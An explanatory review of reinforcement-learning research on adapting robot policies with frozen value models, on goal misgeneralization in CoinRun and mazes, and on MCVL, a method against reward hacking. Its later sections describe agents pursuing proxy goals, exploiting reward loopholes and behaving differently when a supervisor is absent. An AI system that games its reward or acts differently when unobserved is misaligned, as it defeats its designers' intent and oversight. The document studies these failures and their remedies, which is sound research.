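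Engineers often give a walking robot's value model information from the simulator that a real robot can't measure. Alfarra and colleagues gave theirs only what the policy receives, including joint angles, velocities and the speed the operator commands, so it could run on a real robot.

Their baseline method is QMAX:

1. The robot acts with its current policy and stores its observations in a memory, which holds the latest 16,000.
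2. After every 128 steps, it draws about 2,000 observations from the memory at random.
3. It calculates the action that the current policy would take for each observation, and the frozen value model's Q for that action.
4. It changes the policy's parameters by one small step in the direction that raises the average Q.

The method minimises

L = −(1/B) Σ Q(oᵢ, π(oᵢ))

where B is the number of observations in the sample, oᵢ is one of them and π(oᵢ) is the policy's action. This is the DDPG update with Q frozen. It is also close to test-time training without the KL penalty.

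Alfarra and colleagues tried restoring the penalty that keeps the policy close to the original, on a robot with extra weight on one calf. Between no penalty and the strongest one they tried, the return fell from 16.8 to 15.6 with 4 kg and from 14.7 to 13.3 with 5 kg. Without any adaptation, the robot scored 15.3 and 13.0 in a separate set of runs, so the strongest penalty removed most of QMAX's benefit. Such a penalty protects the policy from errors in the value model, but it also limits useful changes when the original policy no longer suits the conditions.

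OPEX worked for Park and colleagues but was ineffective in Alfarra and colleagues' test on rocky ground. Alfarra and colleagues attribute this to the conditions of real deployment: one robot collects a narrow range of observations, the change can be abrupt, and there is little time to adapt. The way OPEX works may also have contributed. It applies the slope at a single observation directly to the robot's next action, so an error in the slope becomes an error in movement. QMAX averages the slope over about 2,000 observations, which lets some errors cancel out, and the policy keeps what it has learned. In Park and colleagues' tests, the dynamics hadn't changed, so the slopes were probably more reliable. Alfarra and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately.

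### TEMPO's two additions

TEMPO, their full method, adds two things to QMAX. The first uses the fact that their value model predicts a whole distribution of possible returns, Z(o,a), instead of only the average, Q(o,a). TEMPO gives a bonus for *entropy*, H, which measures how spread out this forecast is:

L = −(1/B) Σ [Q(oᵢ, π(oᵢ)) + λH(Z(oᵢ, π(oᵢ)))]

The researchers set λ to 0.5. An action with a predicted return of 10 and an entropy of 0.5 then totals 10.25, while one with a predicted return of 9.8 and an entropy of 1.2 totals 10.4, so TEMPO favours the second. The researchers reason that a very confident forecast in unfamiliar conditions may be a mistake, and that a policy that only maximises Q will exploit it.

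This bonus differs from SAC's, which rewards variety in the policy's actions. It also seems to conflict with the usual advice for learning from recorded data, which is to be pessimistic about actions with uncertain values. A wide forecast might mean that an action has many possible outcomes or that the value model has learned little about it.

The second addition changes which observations the robot remembers. Each observation gets a score,

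S(o) = 1 / (Q(o, π(o)) + ε)

where ε is a small constant. An observation with a forecast of 20 gets a score of about 0.05, and one with a forecast of 5 gets about 0.2. When the memory is full, a new observation replaces the one with the lowest score, provided that the new one's score is higher. TEMPO also draws high-scoring observations more often for its updates, so a robot that walks well most of the time but slips occasionally will practise mostly on the slips. The formula needs positive forecasts. A forecast of −5 would get a score of about −0.2, and TEMPO would discard one of its worst moments as an easy one.

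Alfarra and colleagues tested the two additions to QMAX separately and together under six conditions. The average return was 13.3 without adaptation and 15.3 with QMAX alone. It rose to 16.4 with the entropy bonus, 16.8 with the new memory and 17.1 with both. The combined gain over QMAX is smaller than the sum of the separate gains, and the memory alone provides most of it.

It is less clear why the entropy bonus helps. In one difficult test, the entropy of the forecasts fell from 1.15 to 1.05 under QMAX but rose to 1.41 under TEMPO, which earned a higher return. TEMPO maximises this entropy directly, so the rise shows only that the optimisation worked. The researchers take the higher entropy as a sign that the policy keeps a wider range of actions open, but it doesn't show that the robot's actions became more varied or that more varied actions improved its walking.

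### How much of the lost performance came back

In the hardest simulations, Alfarra and colleagues changed the load and the ground together. The unloaded robot scored 25.6 on flat ground.

| Load | Ground | No adaptation | QMAX | TEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg on calf | Slippery, friction 0.10 | 9.2 | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| 2 kg on calf | Slippery, friction 0.15 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 14.4 |
| 2 kg on calf | Rocky, 3 cm | 19.9 | 20.7 | 21.2 |
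| 2 kg on calf | Rocky, 6 cm | 14.5 | 15.9 | 17.5 |
| 5 kg on torso | Slippery, friction 0.10 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| 5 kg on torso | Slippery, friction 0.15 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 5 kg on torso | Rocky, 3 cm | 14.7 | 17.3 | 20.1 |
| 5 kg on torso | Rocky, 6 cm | 7.8 | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| Mean | | 11.2 | 12.3 | 14.1 |

TEMPO did best in all eight conditions. On average, it recovered about a fifth of the return the robot had lost, while QMAX recovered about 8%. TEMPO was most useful with the heavy torso on rocky ground, where it recovered about half of the loss with 3 cm rocks and 38% with 6 cm rocks. It helped much less on the most slippery ground, which suggests that a frozen value model gives better guidance for some changes than for others.

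Maximising Q without the two additions (QMAX) sometimes did not improve the return. On the Go1, another four-legged robot, a 7.5 kg load on the torso reduced the return to 13.6. QMAX left it unchanged, while TEMPO raised it to 16.9. On the G1, a humanoid robot, QMAX produced most of the improvement that TEMPO did. With 5 kg on its torso, the G1 scored 10.0 without adaptation, 17.4 with QMAX and 18.5 with TEMPO.

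The researchers also checked whether adaptation damaged the robot's ordinary walking. In simulation, they gradually increased the load on the Go2's calf or torso while it adapted, then removed the load and stopped the updates. With both QMAX and TEMPO, the robot immediately walked as well as it had before the test. Adapting on flat ground with no load made no measurable difference to the return. This would be expected if the original policy was already close to the value model's preferred actions in familiar conditions, because the slope of Q would then be near zero.

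They then ran TEMPO on a real Go2 with weights attached to its two left calves. The robot adapted for four minutes, using one processor core for the updates. At 50 steps per second, the settings from the simulations would allow fewer than 100 updates in that time. The researchers then tested five commands, with five three-second trials of each. At every step, the robot scored

r = exp(−‖commanded velocity − actual velocity‖²)

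for a maximum of 150 over 150 steps. The average rose from 89.8 without adaptation to 98.7 with TEMPO. All five commands showed a gain, but it ranged from 2.0 points for walking forwards at 0.5 metres per second to 14.8 for walking backwards at the same speed.

The absolute scores are hard to interpret. If the researchers used the formula as printed, a robot standing still would score about 117 when told to walk at 0.5 metres per second, which is more than the real robot scored at that speed with or without TEMPO. Rewards of this kind often divide the error by a constant, which would make standing still score much lower, but the printed formula doesn't include one. The researchers also didn't run QMAX on the real robot, so the test doesn't show whether the entropy bonus and the new memory help outside simulation.

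### Adaptation without a value model

A robot can also adapt without using a value model. Alfarra and colleagues tried Tent, a method from image recognition that makes a model's outputs more confident, but it failed on rocky ground. In 2021, Kumar and colleagues introduced *rapid motor adaptation* (RMA), a method designed for robots. An RMA robot estimates its current conditions from its recent movements and passes the estimate to its policy as an extra input. During training, the robot learns to walk differently when this input changes. RMA therefore applies responses learned in training, while QMAX and TEMPO change the policy according to forecasts of return.

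Alfarra and colleagues tested RMA well outside its training range. RMA had trained with friction between 0.4 and 1.0 and with up to 1 kg added to or removed from the torso. In the tests, friction was between 0.1 and 0.2 and the torso carried 5 to 10 kg. RMA still did better than the same policy with its adaptation switched off. Adding TEMPO improved the results further, so the value model provided useful information that was missing from RMA's estimate of the conditions.

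### Choosing among trained behaviours

QMAX and TEMPO change the policy's parameters, which takes time and might harm the policy. An agent with several trained policies can instead switch between them. *Adapt On-the-Go* (Chen, Chada and colleagues, 2023) gave a Go1 robot a set of behaviours, each with its own policy and value model. At every step, the paper's method, ROAM, picks behaviour i with probability proportional to exp(Vᵢ(s)). If the robot has two behaviours, with values of 6 and 5 in the current state, it picks the first 73% of the time.

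A value model may wrongly give high values to states missing from its training data. For example, a limping behaviour never trained on ice might have a higher estimated value there than one that was. Chen and colleagues therefore train the value models further before the robot goes into use. This extra training continues to correct the forecasts of return, and for each recorded state it also raises the value of the behaviour that visited that state relative to the values of the other behaviours.

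In one simulation, this lowered a behaviour's average value from 746 to 543 in states that other behaviours had visited, while its average value in its own states stayed at about 779. The values that ROAM compares therefore now reflect how familiar a state is as well as the expected return. Chen and colleagues keep the original value models for any further training of the policies.

The researchers tested ROAM by making a simulated robot walk ten metres while its body or footing kept changing. In the first test, the robot had nine limping behaviours, each for a different frozen joint, and other joints froze as it walked. In the second, it had four behaviours, each for low friction under a different foot, and one or two feet became more slippery than any in training.

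The correction for familiarity was essential in the friction test. When Chen and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.01 in the extra training, the robot needed 7,610 steps on average, compared with 772 at a weight of 0.5. Too much weight also hurt, raising the average to 1,466 at 0.9. ROAM could choose a suitable behaviour even when others had more data. When the researchers removed seven-eighths of one behaviour's records and created conditions that suited it, ROAM still chose it 53% of the time, compared with 78% with all its records.

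The full method also uses rewards to improve the behaviours during the test, so it isn't purely steering. Chen and colleagues measured this contribution separately by testing a version that only selected behaviours. In the friction test, that version took 1,268 steps, the full method took 1,018, and a single policy that learned from rewards as it went took 8,089. In the frozen-joint test, they took 1,565, 1,199 and 3,797 steps respectively. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing well among existing behaviours.

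On the real Go1, Chen and colleagues compared ROAM with ordinary walking and with a classifier that picked the behaviour whose records most resembled the current state. The classifier chose from the same behaviours as ROAM but had no value models. The table gives the average time and number of falls or readjustments over three trials.

| Task | Ordinary walking | Classifier | ROAM |
|---|---|---|---|
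| Pull a 6.2 kg load | 45.3 s, 2.3 falls | 42.7 s, 3.0 falls | 25.7 s, 0.7 falls |
| Pull a load that changes weight | 32.0 s, 1.0 falls | 28.3 s, 1.3 falls | 24.3 s, 0.3 falls |
| Walk with roller skates on the front feet | Did not finish | 62.3 s, 2.7 falls | 27.3 s, 1.0 falls |

The robot had never pulled a load or worn skates in training. When it pulled luggage, ROAM often chose the behaviour for a frozen joint on the leg tied to the luggage, so the robot relied mostly on its other three legs. The comparison with the classifier suggests that values helped beyond recognising familiar states, though there were only three trials per task. ROAM can only choose behaviours from its set, and Chen and colleagues note that some situations may be too different from all of them.

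### A value model that takes the dynamics into account

ROAM's value models receive no direct description of how the world currently responds to actions. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Adaptation to New Environments via Policy-Dynamics Value Functions*, added one as an input. Their value model forecasts the return of any policy π from a family of policies, under any dynamics d from a family of environments:

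W(s,π,d) = E[G | s, π, d]

To build it, the researchers train policies in environments that differ in, for example, wind direction or limb length. They save each policy at several stages of training, so the collection contains bad policies as well as good ones, and run all of them in all the training environments. One network learns to summarise the dynamics as a list of numbers, z_d, from a few observed steps. Another summarises each policy as z_π. The value model then learns to predict the return of each combination:

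W = z_πᵀ A(s₀, z_d) z_π

The matrix A depends on the starting state and the dynamics. Because z_π has length 1, the best z_π is A's leading direction, which the agent can calculate directly. If A multiplies one direction by 9 and another by 4, the first is better, with a predicted return of 9. In a new environment, the agent acts for a few steps with an existing policy, infers z_d from what happens, calculates the best z_π and acts on it for the rest of the episode. This requires no rewards or parameter changes.

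This partly solves the problem of the closed bridge. An ordinary frozen value model would give the bridge the same high value after it closed. This one could lower its forecast, but only if the agent's first few steps revealed the closure and the model's training had included closed bridges or something similar. The method assumes that the dynamics stay the same for the whole episode, so the model would still overvalue a bridge that closed halfway through.

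Raileanu and colleagues report that their method outperformed other transfer methods on simulated control tasks with unseen dynamics. Those dynamics came from the same families as the training dynamics. In most of Alfarra and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the robots had trained only on flat ground with no added load.

### Steering an action as it forms

Many recent robot policies generate each action in a series of small steps. A *flow policy*, for example, starts with random numbers and gradually moves them towards a usable action, following a velocity that a network predicts. It can represent several separate good actions, such as grasping a cup from the left or from the right. A policy that outputs a single bell curve might average the two and reach for the middle.

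These policies are easy to train by imitation but hard to train with a value model, because the slope of Q has to pass back through every step and can become unstable on the way. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train the policy purely by imitation and bring in a separately trained value model only when the agent acts. The aim is to sample actions from

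π(a|s) ∝ π̂(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β)

where π̂ is the imitation policy. If it chooses two grasps equally often and their Q values are 2 and 1, then at β = 1 the steered policy should choose the better grasp 73% of the time. At β = 0.5, it should do so 88% of the time. An action that the imitation policy never takes should stay at zero, whatever its Q.

The difficulty is that the value model has learned only about finished actions, while steering has to begin with half-formed ones. Zhou and colleagues' method, Q-guided flow, first estimates where the current action is heading and then uses the slope of Q there:

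â = aₜ + (1 − t)v

aₜ₊δ = aₜ + δ[v + ∇Q(s,â)/β]

Here t runs from 0 to 1 as the action forms, δ is the size of each step, v is the policy's velocity and â is the estimate of the finished action. Suppose a motor command has reached 1 volt at t = 0.5, with a velocity of 2. The method estimates that it will finish at 2 volts. If Q is −(a − 3)², its slope at 2 volts is +2. With δ = 0.1 and β = 2, the command then moves to 1.3 volts instead of 1.2.

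In one comparison, Zhou and colleagues took the slope at the half-formed action instead. This produced actions with higher predicted values than Q-guided flow did, but the agent performed badly because the value model overrated those actions. The same can happen with QMAX and any other method that follows a frozen value model without rewards, so a rise in predicted value does not by itself show that the agent is doing better.

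Q-guided flow outperformed earlier methods that steer during use on 20 simulated manipulation tasks, and slightly outperformed the best method that trains the policy on Q. It also beat a method that takes a few steps up the slope of Q after the action is complete, which is close to OPEX. Choosing the best of 16 complete actions worked slightly better than Q-guided flow but used far more computation. Zhou and colleagues got better results when they replaced the value model with one from a stronger training method, so the quality of the value model still limits steering. All the main tests used the environments that the records came from, so they measured policy extraction rather than adaptation to new conditions.

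*QPILOTS* (2026) describes a similar method. One version estimates a single finished action, and another samples several possible ones. The method uses a group of value models and, on most tasks, subtracts half the standard deviation of their forecasts from the average. This penalises disagreement between the models, which suggests that they lack data. TEMPO instead gives a bonus for a different kind of spread, a wide range of possible returns in a single model's forecast.

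On 50 simulated tasks, the better version of QPILOTS succeeded 48% of the time after learning from records alone and 90% after further learning in the environment. Only the 48% measures steering with a value model trained on records alone, because the value models and the policy both kept learning in the environment. The strongest competing method scored 46% and 85%.

A second experiment, with QPILOTS, reversed the arrangement in TEMPO by freezing the policy and training only a value model from rewards during use. The policy was a vision-language-action model with about three billion parameters, which would have taken a lot of compute to retrain. The researchers chose six robot tasks on which it initially succeeded between 5% and 50% of the time. The simpler version of QPILOTS improved on the frozen policy in all six and was the best method in five. This shows that a value model that learns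 during use can make a fixed policy perform better, but it needs rewards, which TEMPO was designed to work without.

### New conditions, same task

The task stayed the same in all the robot tests with changed conditions. Alfarra and colleagues' robots still had to move at the commanded speed, and Chen and colleagues' robots to walk forwards. The Go2 received different speed commands, but the commanded speed was one of its inputs throughout training, so a new command didn't require it to learn a new goal. Weights, rocks and roller skates caused capability failures, and the value model helped the robots recover some of their skill.

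The tests therefore don't show what happens when the value model has learned the wrong goal. Suppose the delivery robot's value model has learned to value blue doors instead of mail rooms. In a new building with a slippery floor, QMAX might teach the robot to keep its balance and walk efficiently to a closet with a blue door. The forecasts would rise as the robot's walking improved, and without rewards the method couldn't detect that the mail was going to the wrong place.

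## Experiments on whether the original goal survives

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents that make the same kind of mistake as the imaginary delivery robot that prefers blue doors. They also examined what one agent's value model had learned.

### Agents that run past the coin

In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the episode and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dealt competently with the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

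"Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same rewards in training, so the agent couldn't learn the difference from the rewards. Langosco and colleagues consider two conditions necessary for goal misgeneralization. The training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over, because otherwise it memorises a series of moves and fails in new conditions. There must also be a *proxy*, another goal that correlates with the intended one in training but not afterwards. They expect agents to learn a proxy when it is easier to recognise than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback.

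They found similar behaviour in three other tests:

- In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agent kept going to that corner after they had moved the cheese.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line was in its way.
- In a maze with keys and chests, the only reward was for opening a chest, which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

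The yellow gem is only a mistake if the designers cared about shape and not colour, and nothing in the training rewards settled that. The keys are an example of a means that became an end. When keys are scarce, an accurate value model should raise its forecast each time the agent picks one up, and the resulting temporal-difference error would encourage the policy to collect more. The habit then outlasted its usefulness. (This is an inference, since Langosco and colleagues' analysis of the value model covers CoinRun.)

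### A formal definition

Low reward in new conditions could also be a capability failure. In a presentation of the work, Langosco and colleagues give the example of a CoinRun agent whose observations are corrupted by a change in contrast. To separate the two kinds of failure, their formal definition compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that the policy produces. Either the policy is an *agent*, which pursues some reward function R, or it is a *device*, d, which responds to its inputs without pursuing anything:

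p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) η(d)

The sums run over all the reward functions and devices under consideration. η is the prior probability of each one, and p(τ|R) and p(τ|d) are the probabilities of the trajectory τ given reward function R and given device d. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new conditions is low and p_agent(τ) is greater than p_device(τ) on average over its trajectories there. The same quantities indicate which goal it is pursuing, because the probability of R after seeing τ is proportional to p(τ|R) η(R). If the delivery robot goes straight to the closet from wherever it starts, "reach a blue door" predicts its path better than a fixed list of turns does.

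Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a small grid where each possible goal was to reach a particular square. A smaller number in the middle columns means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
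| Gets stuck after the start has moved | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal from any start | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition correctly classifies the policy in the second row as pursuing a goal and the one in the third row as not pursuing one. It is hard to use on anything larger, because the calculation quickly becomes infeasible and nobody knows what probability to give each possible goal. For the video games, Langosco and colleagues therefore looked for a plausible proxy that fitted the behaviour. The definition also covers only the policy's behaviour, so an agent can meet it regardless of what its value model has learned.

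### What the value model scored

Running to the end of a CoinRun level is consistent with at least two proxy goals, "move right" and "reach the end wall". Langosco and colleagues compared the value model's outputs on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The output was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also calculated which parts of the image most affected the output, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

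This makes sense because, during training, the agent was next to both the coin and the wall whenever it was about to earn its reward. A value model could therefore predict the return from the wall alone.

The researchers then put the agent in levels where it could pass through the end wall. An agent that shared the value model's preference would stay at the wall, or go back to it after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. In a typical run, the value model's output was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall.

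The designers wanted the agent to reach the coin, but the value model gave its highest scores at the wall, and the policy moved right. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the value model and the policy have different inductive biases, meaning they tend to learn different things from the same experience. They add that this difference could cause goal misgeneralization even if the value model had learned the true values.

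This value model learned the wrong goal from the right reward, as Byrnes and Skade had argued could happen. But inferring the agent's goal from its value model would have led someone to predict, wrongly, that the agent would stop at the wall. That counts against Herd's view that the value model controls the agent's behavior, at least for an agent trained with PPO that doesn't use its value model to choose actions.

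### If this value model updated this policy

Someone could try to repair the agent by using this value model to update its policy in levels where the coin is in the middle and there are no rewards. Langosco and colleagues did not run this experiment, so what follows is an inference from their measurements.

Suppose the value model outputs 6 in the middle of the level, with or without a coin, 9 at the wall and 7 beyond it. With γ = 0.999, moving from the middle to the wall would produce a total error of about +3, spread over the steps between them, and passing through the wall would produce an error of about −2. Touching the coin would produce no positive error, because the value model's output doesn't depend on it. The policy would learn to run to the wall and stop there. The update would replace the policy's wrong goal with the value model's, and the agent would still leave the coin behind.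 TEMPO, which changes a robot's policy to raise a frozen value model's forecasts, could in principle teach a robot the wrong goal in the same way if its value model had learned a proxy.

Real rewards would change this. If the agent touched the coin and received 10, the error would be 10 + 0 − 6 = +4, and the update would make it more likely to touch the coin again. The inference therefore applies when no rewards arrive, or when the policy maximises the value model itself.

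The disagreement between the policy and the value model may not generalize to other games or algorithms. Langosco and colleagues measured it in only one game, using PPO. PPO uses its value model partly as a baseline, so training doesn't require the policy to prefer the states that the value model scores highest. TD3 and SAC update the policy along the slope of Q, so agents trained with them might show less disagreement.

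The agent had also never seen the states beyond the wall in training, so the value model may have given them lower scores simply because they were unfamiliar. The policy had no reason to learn to stop at a wall, since touching the coin had always ended the episode there. It could simply have learned to always press right. The finding that the value model ignores the coin is better supported, because it doesn't depend on those states.

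### More varied training

The most direct remedy is to train on levels where the intended goal and the proxy call for different behavior. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of levels made the agents pursue it much more often in the test, and randomizing it in a larger share of levels helped more.

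Even a small share of levels with the coin away from the wall could have a large effect, because these levels are so informative. An agent that runs past the coin to the wall gets no reward, although its value model predicted one. This error gives both the policy and the value model a signal that reaching the wall doesn't earn the reward.

Even the agents that had never seen a moved coin picked it up slightly more often than if it had been invisible, so they may not have ignored it completely. The value model's outputs did not reflect this.

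In the maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and varied the region's size. Larger regions led to better performance when the cheese could be anywhere, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. In these mazes, unlike in the 2% of CoinRun levels, the reward was never far from where the proxy would lead the agent. That may explain why the proxy persisted, though the games differ in other ways too.

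This remedy requires designers to know which proxy to separate from the goal. A designer who noticed that the delivery robot's mail room had the only blue door could repaint some doors, but might miss that the room also had the only carpet.

### Correcting the reward afterwards

Another approach is to work out what else the training reward could have meant. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation):

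1. The agent trains on levels with the coin at the right-hand end and records which situations gave a reward.
2. It explores 50 levels with the coin in random places, receiving no rewards, and saves images from the first 50 steps of each.
3. ACE compares the new images with the old ones and produces two hypotheses about the reward. In this test, one corresponded to getting the coin and the other to reaching the right-hand end.
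4. A person looks at one image that scores highly under each hypothesis and picks the right one.
5. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps on the new kind of level, with the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

A more cautious version skips step 4 and maximises the average of the two hypotheses. Armstrong and colleagues tested each agent on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
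|---|---|
| Random choice among moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, with one human choice | 71.70% |

The first row shows how often an agent gets the coin just by passing through it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the standard agent's extra 3.63 points came from surviving longer, because they saw this agent jump against the right-hand wall while the coin was behind the agent. The ACE agent turned back for the coin in the same level.

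The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, so the claim that the result solves the CoinRun problem is too strong. That agent also practised on levels with moved coins, which the standard agent never did, and no comparison isolates the effect of that practice. The method is proprietary, and the company that owns it tested it on only one game. Still, the result suggests that a single choice by a person can settle an ambiguity that the training rewards left open, as long as the method has already found the right alternatives.

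A language model can provide the judgement instead. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used GPT-4 Turbo to supervise an agent in the maze with cheese near the upper right corner. They paused training after two-thirds of its 75 million steps and gave the language model a description of the task and samples of the agent's behaviour. In 80% of their queries, GPT-4 Turbo identified the agent's inability to distinguish the cheese from its location.

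Nait El Barj and Sautory assumed that the designers could not take the obvious next step of training with the cheese in other places, for example because they had no reward function for those mazes. The researchers ran the agent in such mazes without training it, recorded 158 attempts and formed 1,800 pairs from them. They had GPT-4 pick the better attempt in each pair. It tended to pick whichever came second, so they presented each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They then trained a reward model on these judgements and used its scores as the reward to finish training the agent in the original mazes.

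All the agents still earned the maximum reward in training. In mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, the method beat ordinary training for seven sizes of the corner region and matched it for three. The gain was largest at size 4, and there was none at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner during training. This fits the fact that a reward model can only correct an agent when the wrong behaviour differs from the right one. When the cheese is sometimes a few squares from the corner, an agent that heads for the corner first gets a lower score and can learn from it. At size 1, going to the corner always reaches the cheese, so even a perfect reward model has nothing to correct. With large regions, the ordinary agent learned the intended goal fairly well without the method.

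ACE and the language model's feedback both correct the reward and then rely on further training to change the policy. Neither experiment tested whether the value model learned to recognise the coin or the cheese.

### Letting present values judge each update

An agent could also pick up a wrong goal in later training, after learning a good one. Everitt and colleagues showed that an agent with perfect foresight keeps its goal if it judges every change to itself by its present goal. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turned this idea into a method for agents that learn. The method aims to reduce *reward hacking*, in which the agent collects more of the recorded reward while doing worse at what the designers intended. Reward hacking differs from goal misgeneralization, in which the recorded reward would be low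 too, but both raise the question of whether the agent keeps a goal it has already learned.

The method, MCVL, begins with experience that contains no hacking. From this, the agent learns a reward model R̂, which predicts the reward for each step, and a value model Q. It then checks its new experience:

1. The agent takes an action and observes the reward. If this is close to the reward model's prediction, the agent stores the experience and learns from it as usual.
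2. Otherwise, the agent makes two copies of itself. One trains for a set number of updates on the old experience alone, and the other trains for the same number with the new experience included.
3. It runs the two resulting policies, in a simulator or a learned model of the environment, and scores them with its *present* reward and value models.
4. If the policy that learned from the new experience scores at least as well as the other, the agent stores the experience. If not, it discards it and starts a new episode.

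The score for a run of n steps is

R̂₀ + γR̂₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹R̂ₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ,aₙ)

where R̂ₜ is the predicted reward at step t. With the default settings for the grid tasks, γ = 0.95 and n = 30, so the value model's estimate has a weight of about 0.21. If rewards were the same at every step, the reward model would supply 79% of the score. The agent's "present values" are therefore mostly a forecast of individual rewards, with a value model to cover what comes after the run.

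Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on seven tasks, each with a loophole.

| Task | Intended behaviour | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upwards | A cell that pays +5 but draws the agent into moving the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach the goal without crossing a punishment cell | No penalty for crossing when the supervisor is away |
| Tomato Watering | Water dry tomatoes | A bucket that makes every tomato look watered |
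| Rocks and Diamonds | Put diamonds, not rocks, in the goal area | A switch that makes rocks pay +10 |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | +50 for holding the arm in one small region for 15 steps |
| Ant | Run forwards on four legs | A bonus for striking the ground hard at speed |
| HalfCheetah | Run forwards on two legs | A bonus for running fast with the front end very low |

In Box Moving, the agent first learned in a version without the +5, so its reward model predicted no reward from that cell. When the agent got the +5 in the full version, the copy that trained on this experience learned to return to the cell repeatedly, moving the box down. By the agent's current estimates, this behavior earned no bonus and moved the box the wrong way, so the agent rejected the experience. In another version, where the +5 cell didn't interfere with moving the box up, the agent accepted every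 experience and found the best policy.

Across ten training runs per task, the same learning methods without the check exploited the loopholes. Opryshko and colleagues report that on all seven tasks, MCVL's final performance at the intended task was comparable to that of an agent trained on the true reward. On the three robot tasks, it also did much better than a policy that stopped learning after the initial training, so it didn't avoid the loopholes just by refusing to learn. Training on those tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. Only the agents in the robot tasks had a separate policy and value model, trained with TD3. The agents in the grid tasks chose actions directly from their Q values.

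A comparison without the check suggests that the check was often unnecessary. Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the initial training and let the agent learn from its predictions instead of the observed rewards. This did as well as training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. If the frozen model doesn't predict a bonus, the agent gets no reward for seeking it. But in Absent Supervisor, nine of the ten runs with the frozen model ended below the worst run trained on the true reward, while MCVL avoided the collapse. In one Ant run, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model until its predicted return was far above any achievable return, and its real performance collapsed.

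How far ahead the agent looks also matters. A version that compared the policy before and after a single update did not reliably prevent hacking. The policy changes only once the value model has begun to assign the new behaviour a higher value, and by then the reward model has also learned the bonus, so both models score the changed policy higher. MCVL avoids this by training the copies for many updates but scoring them with the current models.

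### When the present values are already wrong

MCVL preserves whatever the agent values at the time of the check. Opryshko and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on how accurate this is. If the score is within ε of the true intended return for both copies, then the agent rejects any experience that would make the intended return more than 2ε worse than training without it. The error satisfies

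ε ≤ (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) × ε_R + γⁿ × ε_Q

where ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors in the reward and value models. With γ = 0.95 and n = 30, this is about 15.7ε_R + 0.21ε_Q. If the reward model is off by up to 0.01 and the value model by up to 0.5, ε is at most 0.26, and the agent might accept an experience that costs it 0.53. The guarantee applies to one decision at a time, so small losses could add up over many of them. In practice the two copies share many of the same errors, which partly cancel when the agent compares them.

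MCVL detected reward hacking less reliably when its estimates were worse. With no initial training, it was no better than its unprotected counterpart in Box Moving, while 300 steps of initial training were enough for all ten runs to avoid the loophole. In Absent Supervisor, Opryshko and colleagues increased the number of supervisors in the picture from one to ten. The task stayed the same, but the networks' reward predictions became inaccurate and the agent detected hacking less consistently. Removing two walls after the initial training also made detection less reliable. In Tomato Watering, the method worked only because the researchers gave the agent a model of the environment that stayed accurate despite the bucket.

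The check can't help if the initial experience already rewards the wrong thing. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle and collect boosts instead of following the course. A reward model that had learned to assign high reward to boosts would also score circling highly. They warn that a badly calibrated starting estimate can entrench bad preferences.

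This might happen in CoinRun, though nobody has reported testing it. Suppose an agent's reward and value models have learned that the end wall is worth 10 and the coin is worth nothing. It then touches a coin in the middle of a level and receives 10. The unexpected reward triggers a check that compares two copies of the agent, one that learns from the experience and one that doesn't. The first copy starts going for coins. The agent's current models score it lower, because they predict that it will end episodes early for no reward while the second copy still reaches the wall. The agent would therefore discard the one experience that could have corrected its goal. MCVL can't distinguish a loophole from a correction, because both are rewards that the agent didn't expect and doesn't yet value.

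### Steering a fixed policy towards a new goal

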